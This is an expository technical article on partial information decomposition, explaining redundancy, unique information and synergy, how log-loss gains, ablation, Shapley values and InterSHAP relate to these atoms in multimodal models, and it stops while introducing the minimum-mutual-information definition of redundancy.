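# Partial information decomposition as a method for attributing predictive performance to input modalities

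## The question and the information measures behind it

Partial information decomposition (PID) is an information-theoretic method for dividing up what several variables reveal about another variable. With two sources and one target, it separates the information that either source supplies by itself, the information that only one of them supplies, and the information available only from the two together. Williams and Beer (2010) proposed it as a general tool in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. Machine-learning researchers later applied it to multimodal models, which predict from more than one modality, or kind of input, such as images, text, audio or gene data. Adding a modality often improves a model's predictions, and PID is used to measure, in bits, what the new input contributed.

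Sarcasm detection shows why the question is hard. *Sarcasm in Sight and Sound* (Bhosale, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The cake is so delicious!", which nobody could classify as sarcastic or sincere without hearing the speaker's tone or seeing the speaker's face. A detector given the audio should therefore do better than one given the transcript, and sometimes it does. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts text, audio and video, on MUStARD++, a collection of 1,202 labelled clips from television shows. The paper reports macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights the sarcastic and sincere classes equally. Without training on the task, the model scored 53.9 from the transcript, 58.6 from the audio and 61.8 from both.

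A gain of 7.9 points over text does not show what the audio contributed. The audio may have supplied tone of voice, which a transcript lacks. It may only have repeated the words, since the model can transcribe speech, as Li and colleagues point out. Or the useful information may have been a mismatch between words and tone, which neither input contains alone. The gain is also less certain than it looks. With audio added, the model caught 23 sarcastic clips it had missed and corrected one false alarm, but it also produced 11 new false alarms and missed two sarcastic clips it had previously caught. That is a net improvement of 11 clips in a test set of 181, and after correcting for multiple comparisons, Li and colleagues found no significant overall change from adding any modality.

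Single-input scores don't settle the question either. *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)* (Castro, Hazarika and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the original MUStARD dataset, reported that a simple classifier reached an F-score of 64.6 from text, 64.6 from audio and 66.2 from both. Even when two inputs give identical scores, the classifier may be getting different clips right from each. Going further requires a measure of how much an input reveals about the answer, and a way to compare what two inputs reveal.

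### Entropy, mutual information and conditional mutual information

Entropy, written H(Y), measures uncertainty about a variable Y before anyone has looked at anything else:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log2 p(y)

The sum runs over the possible values of Y, and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right. MUStARD++ contains 601 sarcastic and 601 sincere clips, so the entropy of its label is exactly 1 bit, and no combination of inputs can provide more than 1 bit of information about it.

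Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing X:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains once X is known. As an invented example, suppose a transcript cue, such as whether the speaker is praising something, matches the sarcasm label in three clips out of four, equally often for both labels. Knowing the cue shifts the odds from 50:50 to 75:25. The entropy of a 75:25 split is 0.811 bits, so the cue carries 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits about the label. This is low because guessing is already right 50 percent of the time. A tone-of-voice cue that matches the label nine times in ten carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Mutual information is zero only when the two variables are independent, so it is more general than correlation and detects any statistical dependence, linear or not.

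Conditional mutual information measures what a second input adds for someone who already has the first:

I(X2;Y|X1) = H(Y|X1) − H(Y|X1,X2)

Adding the conditional mutual information to the first input's mutual information gives the total for the pair, I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y|X1). In the example, let X1 be the transcript cue and X2 the tone cue, and suppose the transcript cue is a garbled copy of the tone cue that agrees with it about 81 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to the label. Knowing the transcript cue leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label. Learning the tone cue as well reduces that to 0.469, so the tone cue adds 0.342 bits. If the tone cue is known first, the transcript cue adds nothing, because it is just a less accurate version of the tone cue. The pair therefore carries 0.531 bits, the same as the tone cue alone.

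Conditional mutual information measures the contribution of audio as whatever it adds to text. However, the measured contribution of an input can include information that the input does not hold by itself. The standard example is XOR (exclusive or). Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

| X1 | X2 | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
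| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose X1 is 0. Then Y is 0 in one of the two remaining rows and 1 in the other, so the odds are still 50:50. The same holds for every value of either input. Each input alone therefore carries 0 bits about Y, while the two together carry the full 1 bit. Conditional mutual information assigns that bit to whichever input is considered second, so I(X2;Y|X1) and I(X1;Y|X2) both equal 1 bit. Both calculations are correct, but adding them credits the inputs with 2 bits when together they carry only 1.

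In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) compare this kind of case to an encrypted letter and a second letter explaining how to decrypt it. Neither letter reveals the message on its own, so it is a mistake to ask how much of it came in each envelope. Sarcasm would be a pure XOR if praise in a flat voice and complaint in a cheerful voice were always sarcastic, the matching combinations were always sincere, and all four were equally common. Real clips don't follow this pattern exactly. Castro and colleagues describe a compliment delivered with an indifferent voice and face, where the clash reveals the sarcasm, but they also warn that sarcasm need not involve any conflict between modalities.

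### Why interaction information fails

Before PID, the usual measure for three variables was interaction information, also known as co-information. It compares what X1 reveals about Y on its own with what X1 reveals once X2 is known:

I(X1;X2;Y) = I(X1;Y) − I(X1;Y|X2)

Williams and Beer, among others, subtract in the opposite order, which flips the sign. With the order used here, a positive value means that the inputs overlap, because X2 already supplies some of the information X1 offers. For example, the value is +1 when both inputs are copies of a fair-bit target. A negative value means that X1 is more informative when X2 is known than it is alone, as with XOR, where the value is −1. Neuroscientists used the sign to decide whether groups of neurons carried overlapping or cooperative information about a stimulus.

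The measure can be negative, which is hard to interpret and drew many complaints. Its more serious defect appears when overlap and cooperation occur together. The table below gives four small systems built from independent fair bits A, B and C.

| System | I(X1;Y) | I(X2;Y) | I(X1,X2;Y) | I(X1;X2;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies: X1 = X2 = Y = A | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| XOR: X1 = A, X2 = B, Y = A xor B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
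| Separate bits: X1 = A, X2 = B, Y = both A and B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shared bit plus XOR: X1 = A and B, X2 = A and C, Y = A and (B xor C) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the separate-bits system, each input provides its own piece of the target, with no redundancy or synergy. In the bottom row, both inputs contain the bit A, which gives one bit of redundancy, and they must be combined to get B xor C, which gives one bit of synergy. Interaction information is zero in both systems, because in the bottom row the redundancy and synergy cancel. Williams and Beer give another example, with a three-valued target and two binary sources, in which half a bit of each cancels to zero.

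Interaction information becomes less useful for attribution with more inputs. Williams and Beer compared two systems with three sources each. In one, the target is the parity of three independent bits, so all three are necessary to determine it. In the other, every source is a copy of the target. The interaction information is +1 bit in both, so it is no use for attribution because it can't distinguish complete cooperation from complete duplication.

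### The four atoms

Williams and Beer's remedy was to keep overlap and cooperation as separate quantities from the start. For two sources, PID has four parts, which they called atoms:

- Redundancy, R, is information about the target that either source supplies by itself.
- Unique information, U1 and U2, is information that one source supplies and the other does not.
- Synergy, S, is information available only from the sources together.

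In the sarcasm example, the words, present in both transcript and recording, would be a natural place to look for redundancy. A tone that signals sarcasm whatever the speaker happens to be saying would count as unique to the audio, and a clash between words and tone as synergy. The atoms have to add up to the ordinary mutual informations:

R + U1 = I(X1;Y)

R + U2 = I(X2;Y)

R + U1 + U2 + S = I(X1,X2;Y)

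These equations explain the problems above. Subtracting the second from the third gives U1 + S = I(X1;Y|X2). Conditional mutual information therefore combines an input's unique information with the synergy between the inputs, and in XOR it counts the same bit of synergy for both inputs. Interaction information is (R + U1) − (U1 + S), or R − S. It is negative when synergy exceeds redundancy and zero when the two are equal, however large they are.

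The atoms also depend on which variable is the target. Mutual information between two variables is symmetric, but the synergy of X1 and X2 about Y need not equal the synergy of Y and X2 about X1, as Williams and Beer note. Any attribution therefore requires specifying the target first.

There are three equations and four unknowns, so the three mutual informations on the right-hand side, which data can in principle supply, don't determine the atoms. In the last two rows of the table, for example, the mutual informations are identical (1, 1 and 2 bits), but the natural reading of one system is U1 = U2 = 1 and of the other R = S = 1, with the remaining atoms zero in each case. No formula that uses only those three numbers could distinguish the two systems. One atom, usually redundancy, needs its own definition, and the equations then give the rest. Classical information theory contains no such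 definition, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 proposals for one, with no consensus among them.

This matters more in some cases than in others. If no atom may be negative, a requirement that most but not all definitions aim to meet, then R is at most the smaller of I(X1;Y) and I(X2;Y) and at least the larger of zero and the interaction information. For the garbled transcript cue, both limits are 0.189 bits, so R = 0.189, U2 = 0.342, and the other two atoms are zero, which means the transcript holds no information about Y that the tone lacks. For XOR, both limits are zero, so R is zero. But in the separate-bits system, the limits allow any R from 0 to 1 bit, so the attribution depends entirely on the chosen definition.

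The number of atoms grows with the number of sources because mixed kinds appear, such as information available either from the text alone or from the audio and video combined. Three sources give 18 atoms, and eight give more than 5 × 10^22.

### From neuroscience to multimodal learning

Williams and Beer wrote partly with neuroscience in mind. In their main example, the target is a stimulus, the sources are the responses of different neurons, and the aim is to separate what individual neurons convey from what only their combination conveys. Liardi and colleagues list later applications to biological and artificial neural networks, gene regulation, cellular automata (grids of cells that update by simple rules) and labour markets. Over the same years, most theoretical work focused on the missing definition.

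*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) brought the method into mainstream multimodal machine learning, joining what it called "two previously disjoint research fields". Machine-learning researchers had long discussed shared and complementary modalities, often measuring these properties with interaction information or conditional mutual information, with the confusions described above. Because the atoms are hard to estimate from inputs as complex as video or speech, Liang and colleagues built two estimators for an existing definition of them and applied these to a range of standard datasets. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 170 recent studies, treats the 2023 paper as central to later work.

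On MUStARD, one of the datasets, Liang and colleagues estimated R = 0.14, U1 = 0.01, U2 = 0.01 and S = 0.30 bits, and read the high synergy as a sign that sarcasm often lies in a contradiction between what is said and how it is said. These estimates imply that each modality carries 0.15 bits alone and that the pair carries 0.46. If those totals are right, any decomposition without negative atoms must put synergy between 0.16 and 0.31 bits, so the finding of substantial synergy holds under any such decomposition. But each unique term could be anywhere from 0 to 0.15 bits, so the conclusion that neither modality carries much unique information depends on the definition of redundancy.

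## What a gain in performance reveals about each input

A typical experiment gives one score for a model with a single input and another for a model with two, but it doesn't measure the atoms directly. When the score is log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct answer, the difference between the two scores is exactly a sum of atoms from the previous section plus a contribution from the models' own errors.

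### Log loss and excess error

Let p(y|x) be the true probability of answer y given input x, and q(y|x) the probability a model assigns to it. Adding and subtracting log2 p(Y|X) inside the average splits the expected log loss into two parts:

E[−log2 q(Y|X)] = H(Y|X) + E[log2 (p(Y|X) / q(Y|X))]

The first part is the conditional entropy, and no model's loss can go below it. The second part is the model's excess error, ε. It is an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

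*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses this split to connect performance with information. A model that ignores its inputs and predicts the true base rates has a log loss of H(Y). An ideal model that predicts Y from X has a log loss of H(Y|X). The difference between the two losses is the mutual information I(X;Y).

Now take two trained models, one that sees only X1 and one that sees both inputs:

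L1 = H(Y|X1) + ε1

L12 = H(Y|X1,X2) + ε12

The difference between the two entropies is the conditional mutual information I(X2;Y|X1), which equals U2 + S. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore gives

L1 − L12 = U2 + S + ε1 − ε12

The gain from adding a second input consists of that input's unique information, the synergy between the two inputs, and any difference in how well the two models learned. It doesn't include the redundant information (R) or the first input's unique information (U1), because the one-input model already has access to both.

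Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, analyse a remainder of the same form. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a language model's internal representations to find out what those representations encode. The difference between two probes' losses equals the information gained plus the difference between their excess errors. These errors cancel if both probes fit the true probabilities equally well, but checking that would require knowing the true probabilities, which are unknown.

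The transcript cue from the previous section shows how large the remainder can get. An ideal model of that cue predicts with 75 percent confidence and has a log loss of 0.811 bits. Suppose poor training produces a model that predicts with 95 percent confidence instead. It is still right 75 percent of the time, but its log loss is 1.136 bits, of which 0.325 is excess error. An ideal model that uses both the transcript and tone cues has a log loss of 0.469 bits. Compared with the poorly trained model, tone appears to contribute 0.667 bits, almost twice its true contribution of 0.342.

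A weak baseline can make an input appear to contribute when it adds no information. The transcript cue adds no information to the tone cue. But if the tone-only model predicts with 99 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time, its loss is 0.677 bits, and a well-trained model with both cues will have a loss 0.208 bits lower. A researcher would credit the transcript with that difference, although only the model's confidence improved.

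Errors in the two-input model have the opposite effect and reduce the measured gain. For example, an ensemble can train a separate model on each input and average their predictions. On XOR, each model can do no better than 50:50, and neither can their average, so the loss stays at 1 bit. The measured gain is zero although S is 1 bit, because the ensemble's excess error is also 1 bit. In *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in trained networks, where ensembles fell far behind on data rich in synergy. Jointly trained models, which process the inputs together, underperformed instead on an even mixture of redundant and unique examples. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the easiest modality dominating training and suppressing the other.

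The attribution for a given dataset also depends on how many examples the models train on and how often they see them. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) trained models on images and audio recordings of digits, with one part of the label depending on both. Loss on that part stayed at chance until training included about 2,900 paired examples and about 40,000 presentations of them, counting repeats. Until then, ε12 includes all of the synergy S, so the gain measured from adding the audio would include none of it.

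A model's expected loss is never below H(Y|X), so H(Y) minus that loss never overstates I(X;Y), as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The difference between two models' losses, however, can overstate or understate conditional mutual information, and it can be negative even though conditional mutual information cannot.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) makes the comparison fairer by training the same kind of classifier twice, once on both sources and once with zeros in place of the second source, so that both models have the same form. Earlier probing work often trained a model on each source separately and subtracted the scores. In terms of PID atoms, that difference is (R + U2) − (R + U1) = U2 − U1, so a source with unique information can still get a negative score if the other source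 has more.

Subtracting scores and conditional probing gave different results for ELMo, an early language model. Subtracting scores gave its first layer 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond what the word alone provides, and its second layer 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the apparent difference between the layers.

Hewitt and colleagues also raise the harder question of whether excess error is always an error. An encrypted document carries as much Shannon information about its topic as the plain text does, yet no practical classifier can use that information. Adding the plain text sharply lowers a classifier's loss, although by the identity above the entire gain is excess error in the baseline. Hewitt and colleagues prefer to measure usable information, which depends on the lowest loss that a chosen family of models can reach. By that measure, the plain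 text made a real contribution. Both positions are reasonable, but Shannon information depends only on the data, while usable information also depends on the model family. A claim that audio "added 0.3 bits" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind of information was measured.

### Ablation and Shapley scores in atoms

Suppose now that all the models are ideal, so that the excess errors vanish. The common attribution scores then become short sums of atoms.

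Training a model on input 1 alone measures I(X1;Y), which is U1 + R. Ablation starts with both inputs and measures the loss from removing one, which for input 1 is U1 + S. Covert and colleagues observe that each approach can understate an input's importance. Two perfectly correlated inputs both look unimportant under ablation, since either can replace the other, while inputs that complement each other look weaker than they are when tested alone.

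The Shapley value is a compromise between the two. It comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Add the inputs one at a time, record how much each one lowers the loss when it arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. With two inputs there are two orders. Input 1 contributes U1 + R if it arrives first and U1 + S if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is

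U1 + (R + S)/2

Much of the method's appeal is that the two inputs' values add up to the total information. It is also the only rule that meets a specific set of fairness conditions, including equal credit for inputs with identical contributions and no credit for an input that has no effect in any combination.

Researchers who want to know about cooperation as well use an interaction score. For two inputs, the Shapley interaction compares the pair's total with the sum of what each achieves alone:

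I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y) = S − R

This is the interaction information of the previous section with its sign reversed, and it has the same defect. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) derives both results for two attributes and describes this score, which it calls "game synergy", as synergy minus redundancy.

The table gives all four scores, in bits, for the four small systems from the previous section. The first three scores are the same for either input.

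| System | Input alone | Removal from the pair | Shapley value | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |
| Separate bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared bit plus XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If two inputs are copies, either can be discarded without reducing performance, whereas with XOR, discarding either input removes all predictive performance. The Shapley values are the same in both cases. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the case of copies as an objection to Shapley values, because two identical models each receive half the credit, which doesn't show that one of them is superfluous.

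Adding the other columns separates copies from XOR but doesn't separate the last two rows from each other, because all four scores are calculated from three mutual informations that are the same in both systems. Subtracting the removal score from the score for the input alone gives R − S again.

The garbled transcript cue shows a milder version of the problem. Its 0.189 bits are entirely redundant with the tone cue, so its Shapley value is 0.094 and the tone cue's is 0.437. *MinShap* (2026) describes a similar problem in feature selection, where each variable in a chain is a noisy copy of the one before. The first variable adds nothing once the others are available, yet its Shapley value is positive. Giving credit to a redundant input is a fault only for some purposes. Someone deciding whether to pay for a microphone needs to know how much performance would drop without it, and a Shapley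 value will mislead them. But measuring that drop is useless for dividing credit between two microphones that recorded the same thing, because it assigns zero to both.

Ma and Narayanan reach the same limit in their work on scaling laws, which predict how a model's loss falls as its training data grows. They train models until the loss stops improving, to keep the excess errors small, and express the drops in loss in terms of atoms. From these drops they recover R + U1, R + U2 and S − R, "but not R or S in isolation". For example, each label in their digit data has four digits. One appears only in the image, one only in the audio, and one in both, while the fourth is the final digit of a sum that requires both. After label noise is added, every atom is 1.758 nats (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information, about 1.44 bits). S − R is therefore zero, even though R and S are both large.

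Their figures for VQA-v2, a collection of questions about images, show how the losses limit the possible values of redundancy (R) and synergy (S). The answers have an entropy of 4.828 nats. Loss levels off at 4.169 with the image alone, 2.683 with the question alone and 2.411 with both. Subtracting each loss from the entropy shows that the image carries 0.659 nats about the answer, the question 2.145 and the pair 2.417, so S − R is −0.387. If no atom is negative, R lies between 0.387 and 0.659 and S between 0 and 0.272.

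To pick a point in that range, Ma and Narayanan shuffled the questions among examples with the same most common answer. This largely preserves the link between question and answer but breaks the link between question and image. The loss rose by about 0.144 nats to 2.556, and they took this increase as S. The value is near the middle of the permitted range, but it depends on their choice to define synergy as the increase in loss from shuffling. The three losses don't imply that definition.

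In extreme cases, losses can determine the atoms. On NLVR2, where a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true, Ma and Narayanan's single-input models did no better than guessing. If that reflects the data, R + U1 and R + U2 are both zero, and any information the pair provides must be synergy. But the models may instead have failed to learn, since some of the two-input runs on the same data also stayed at chance.

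### Accuracy and bits assign credit differently

The identity holds for log loss. Most papers instead report accuracy or a similar score, which can lead to a different division of credit even when every model is perfect.

Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 only when both are 1 (logical AND). Y is 0 in three cases out of four, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. If X1 is 0, Y is 0. If X1 is 1, Y equals X2, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning X1 therefore leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits, which means X1 carries 0.311 bits about Y. Learning X2 as well removes the remaining 0.5 bits.

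The gains are different when measured by accuracy. With no input, always guessing 0 is right 75 percent of the time. With X1 alone, the best guess is still 0 when X1 is 0, and both guesses are equally good when X1 is 1, so accuracy stays at 75 percent. With both inputs, accuracy reaches 100 percent.

| Inputs available | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Information (bits) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
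| None | 0.811 | 0 | 75% |
| X1 only | 0.5 | 0.311 | 75% |
| X1 and X2 | 0 | 0.811 | 100% |

Measured by accuracy, the first input, X1, contributed nothing and the second contributed all 25 points, but adding them in the opposite order reverses these contributions. Measured by log loss, X1 supplied 38 percent of the information. The two measures differ because X1 often makes a probable answer certain. This lowers log loss but doesn't change accuracy, which depends only on which answer the model ranks first.

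The choice of measure also affects the interaction. In accuracy, each input of AND adds 0 points alone and the pair adds 25, the same pattern of pure synergy as XOR. In bits, S − R is 0.189, which is compatible with substantial redundancy. The definition that Liang and colleagues adopted gives R = 0.311 and S = 0.5 with no unique information, and both of their estimators recovered those values. Other definitions can divide the same totals differently, but none could make AND equivalent to XOR, because each input of AND carries information by itself.

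No general formula converts one score into the other. For example, an input that allows at most 75 percent accuracy on a balanced two-way label can carry different amounts of information. It carries 0.189 bits if it always shifts the odds to 75:25, but 0.5 bits if it settles the answer completely in half the cases and reveals nothing in the rest. For the same reason, the 7.9 points of macro-F1 that Qwen2.5-Omni gained over text on MUSTARD++ do not correspond to any particular amount of U2 + S.

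Accuracy is appropriate when a decision depends only on the top-ranked answer. A doctor who would order another test at 60 percent confidence but not at 99 needs a score closer to log loss. Atoms in bits can't explain a gain in accuracy because they don't measure accuracy.

### Decomposing the label or the model's output

So far the target has been the true answer, Y. This is a label decomposition, which divides I(X1,X2;Y) and concerns what helps prediction. A researcher can also use the model's own answer, Ŷ, as the target. This output decomposition divides I(X1,X2;Ŷ) and concerns what drives the model's decisions, right or wrong, rather than how well the model performs.

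A sarcasm detector might call every loud clip sarcastic and every quiet clip sincere. If half the clips are loud, and loudness is unrelated to sarcasm or to the words, the detector is right half the time, because loudness carries 0 bits of information about the label. An output decomposition still assigns the audio 1 bit of unique information, the maximum for a two-way answer, because loudness alone determines the detector's output.

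Atoms computed from a model's output also tend to be larger than those computed from the real labels. If a model always gives the same answer to the same inputs, the inputs fully determine Ŷ, so I(X1,X2;Ŷ) equals H(Ŷ). Real labels usually contain noise that the inputs cannot explain, which lowers I(X1,X2;Y) below H(Y).

Liang and colleagues observed this gap when they trained ten kinds of model on artificial datasets and decomposed the predictions. The model atoms were consistently higher than the dataset atoms. On datasets that each centred on one kind of information, the models averaged 0.41 bits of redundancy, 0.37 of unique information and 0.21 of synergy. BATCH, their neural-network estimator, gave 0.29, 0.30 and 0.15 for the datasets themselves. Some of the difference may be estimation error, since the dataset estimates fell well below the amounts built into the data, but noiseless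 outputs would tend to produce a gap even with perfect estimates.

When the target is Ŷ, the sum of a model's atoms measures information about Ŷ, and it can reach its maximum in a model that performs no better than chance, as with the loudness detector. Liang and colleagues report that this sum is a good indicator of a model's test performance, but they explain the result by incorrectly equating the sum with the information the inputs carry about Y. The association with performance is a finding about the models they trained and does not follow from the definitions.

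Liang and colleagues also tested whether a model's output atoms predict how much its performance drops when an input is missing. The drop had a correlation of 0.8 with the missing input's unique information (U). Large drops accompanied high U, but they also occurred in some cases with low U. Among cases with U of at most 0.05, the drop had a correlation of 0.73 with synergy and 0.01 with redundancy.

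This pattern is expected from the log-loss identity. Removing an input raises log loss by U + S, so both should matter and R should not. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the identity relates label atoms to log loss, whereas these atoms describe model outputs. A high correlation also does not establish that a bit of U counts as much as a bit of S, as the identity requires. A stronger test would plot the increase in log loss against U + S and check for a slope of 1. Liang and colleagues turned to synergy after noticing drops that U left unexplained. Such an after-the-fact explanation would normally be suspect, but here the role of S follows from the identity, independently of their data.

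The near-zero correlation with redundancy is the least obvious of the three results, because a trained model does not have to behave that way. Suppose X1 and X2 are identical copies of a fair-bit label, and training produces a model that uses only X1. A new model trained without X1 would lose nothing, as it could use X2. But replacing X1 with random values in the existing model and averaging its predictions gives each label a probability of 50%. The loss rises by one bit, although U1 + S is zero. In terms of the identity, the whole bit is excess error, because the masked model predicts much worse than a model trained on X2 alone could.

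In theory, Covert and colleagues fill in a missing input by sampling from its distribution given the remaining inputs. In the example, X2 would then restore X1 exactly, so removing X1 would not reduce performance. Sampling this way is difficult with complex data, so in practice they sample the missing input independently of the others, which they acknowledge weakens the connection with information. However, the practical version always gives a score of zero to an input the model doesn't use, whereas the theoretical version can give such an input a nonzero score because it is correlated with one the model does use. The practical version is therefore a more direct test of whether a lending model uses an applicant's race, but it can give race a score of zero while the model relies on a correlated variable such as postcode.

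### InterSHAP

InterSHAP is designed to measure how far a trained model's output depends on combining modalities, whether or not that output is correct. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*. They wanted a measure that would work without labels, for individual cases, and with more than two inputs.

The procedure masks every possible subset of the modalities and records the model's output for each. From these outputs it calculates a Shapley interaction for each pair of modalities. For each modality, it also calculates the part of the Shapley value that remains after subtracting that modality's interactions. It averages each term over the dataset and takes the absolute value. InterSHAP is the share of their sum that comes from interactions.

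With two modalities the formulas reduce to something simple. Let a1 and a2 be the average changes in output from revealing each modality alone, and a12 the average change from revealing both. The interaction is d = a12 − a1 − a2, and

InterSHAP = |d| / (|a1| + |a2| + |d|)

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial datasets of 20,000 examples, with about 100 features in each modality. They first replaced the trained model with the exact XOR function that generated the labels. InterSHAP was then 99.7 percent on data with pure synergy and 0 percent on data where one modality held all the information. Next, they trained neural networks and compared InterSHAP with PID synergy and with EMAP, which they used to measure how many F1 points a model gained from interactions.

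| Dataset | InterSHAP | PID synergy | F1 points from interactions (EMAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One modality holds everything | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0 |
| Pure synergy | 98.0% | 0.39 | 43.5 |
| Same information in both | 38.6% | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| Random labels | 57.8% | 0.48 | 0.6 |

The results in the first two rows are what a working measure should produce. In the random-label row, nothing in the inputs helps to predict the label, so every atom of a correct label decomposition is zero and the network performs no better than chance. The network still learned some rule, and more than half of that rule's effect on the output came from combining the modalities, which is what InterSHAP measures. EMAP is almost zero because it counts only interactions that improve the score. The PID figure of 0.48 cannot describe information about the label, so it must reflect the network's outputs or an error in estimation.

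InterSHAP's independence from performance is a strength for debugging, as Wenderoth and colleagues say. But it also means that InterSHAP alone cannot explain a gain in performance, because a model's InterSHAP could rise from 10 to 50 percent without its predictions improving.

The redundant dataset shows another limitation of InterSHAP, which can count overlap as interaction because its formula uses absolute values. Suppose a model's output rises by a when it receives either of two copies, and also by a when it receives both. Then d = a − a − a = −a, and InterSHAP is one third, although the model does not need to combine the copies. The trained network's 38.6 percent is close to that but seems to have a different cause. In Wenderoth and colleagues' breakdown of the network's average prediction, about 0.19 of a 0.49 rise in probability comes from a positive interaction, which suggests that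 the network was combining two copies when one would have been enough. The InterSHAP percentage does not distinguish between these cases.

InterSHAP mainly adds to PID a percentage scale and the ability to examine individual cases. It reports the share of a model's behaviour that comes from interactions, whereas a synergy of 0.39 bits is hard to interpret without knowing the total. Wenderoth and colleagues applied it to a classifier that identifies types of blood-forming cell from RNA and protein measurements. Interactions accounted for at most 1.9 percent of the classifier's behaviour overall, and EMAP detected none. Yet predictions for the rarest classes, such as B-cell progenitors with 97 of the 7,132 cells, depended heavily on interactions. An average over the dataset, in bits or in accuracy, would not show this. Single-case scores are less stable, though. When averaged over individual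 examples, the network's InterSHAP score on purely synergistic data fell from 98.0 to 85.8 percent.

PID synergy and InterSHAP can complement each other. *InfMasking* (Wen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method meant to make models use synergy. It reports PID synergy about the task label in the learned representations and InterSHAP for the trained predictors, and both increased along with predictive performance. The label synergy is relevant to usefulness, while InterSHAP indicates that the final predictor combined its inputs.

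The evidence for InterSHAP is weaker with more than two modalities. On data intended to be purely synergistic, the network's InterSHAP score fell from 98.0 percent with two modalities to 88.8 with three and 64.1 with four. Wenderoth and colleagues suggest that the data was no longer purely synergistic, because their extended XOR makes the label true only when exactly one modality contains a 1, so 1s in two modalities are enough to determine the label. They also point out that the networks learned the task less well, with F1 falling from 94.4 to 76.4. They accept that the index itself may contribute, since it works with pairs of modalities.

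Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove that pairwise scores fail on a closely related problem. The label is the parity of three independent fair bits, so any two of them give no information about the label without the third. With a perfect predictor and squared error, the Shapley interaction index spreads the three-way effect over the pairs and gives each a value of magnitude 1/4, which would wrongly suggest three separate pairwise interactions. The Shapley-Taylor index, a variant that keeps interactions of different sizes apart, gives every pair zero, which would wrongly suggest that the bits don't interact at all.

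Their alternative measures how much an input lowers the loss when added to each possible set of other inputs. The input's unique part is the smallest reduction. Its redundant part is the reduction it achieves alone minus the smallest, and its synergistic part is the largest reduction minus the one it achieves alone. On the three-bit parity problem, this correctly gives each input 0 unique, 0 redundant and 1/2 synergistic. The method masks inputs in an existing model instead of retraining. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) splits an input's removal score into the same three parts and identifies which other variables produce the redundancy and which produce the synergy.

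The approach still cannot separate redundancy from synergy when there are only two inputs. Each input then has only two contexts, alone and with the other input, and the reduction it achieves alone is always either the smallest or the largest. So one of the redundant and synergistic parts must be zero, and the other is the difference between R and S. In both the separate-bits system and the shared-bit-plus-XOR system, each input lowers the ideal log loss by 1 bit in either context. The method therefore assigns each input 1 bit of unique information in both systems, which is correct only for the separate-bits system.

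## Competing definitions of redundancy and how they change the attribution

The separate-bits system and the shared-bit-plus-XOR system have the same three mutual informations, so only a definition of redundancy can distinguish them. Some definitions do not, because they use less of the data. Minimum mutual information (MMI) uses only the two single-source mutual informations. The original measure by Williams and Beer treats each outcome of the target separately. The BROJA definition, named after its five authors' initials, uses the full joint distribution of each source with the target.

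### The original measure and MMI

Mutual information is an average over the target's outcomes, so two sources can carry equal amounts while being informative about different outcomes. Williams and Beer therefore started from specific information, the average reduction in surprise about one outcome y that comes from knowing a source:

I(Y=y;X) = Σ p(x|y) [log2 (1/p(y)) − log2 (1/p(y|x))]

The sum runs over the values of X. Redundancy is the smaller of the two sources' specific informations for each outcome, averaged over outcomes:

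R = Σ p(y) min{I(Y=y;X1), I(Y=y;X2)}

In one published example, the target is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. X1 reveals only whether the target is 2, and X2 reveals only whether it is 1. Each source provides 1.585 bits about the outcome it detects and 0.585 bits about each of the others. The smaller of the two sources' values is 0.585 bits for every outcome, so the redundancy is 0.585 bits. The decomposition then gives each source 0.333 bits of unique information and leaves 0.333 bits of synergy.

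MMI takes the minimum after averaging instead of before:

R = min{I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y)}

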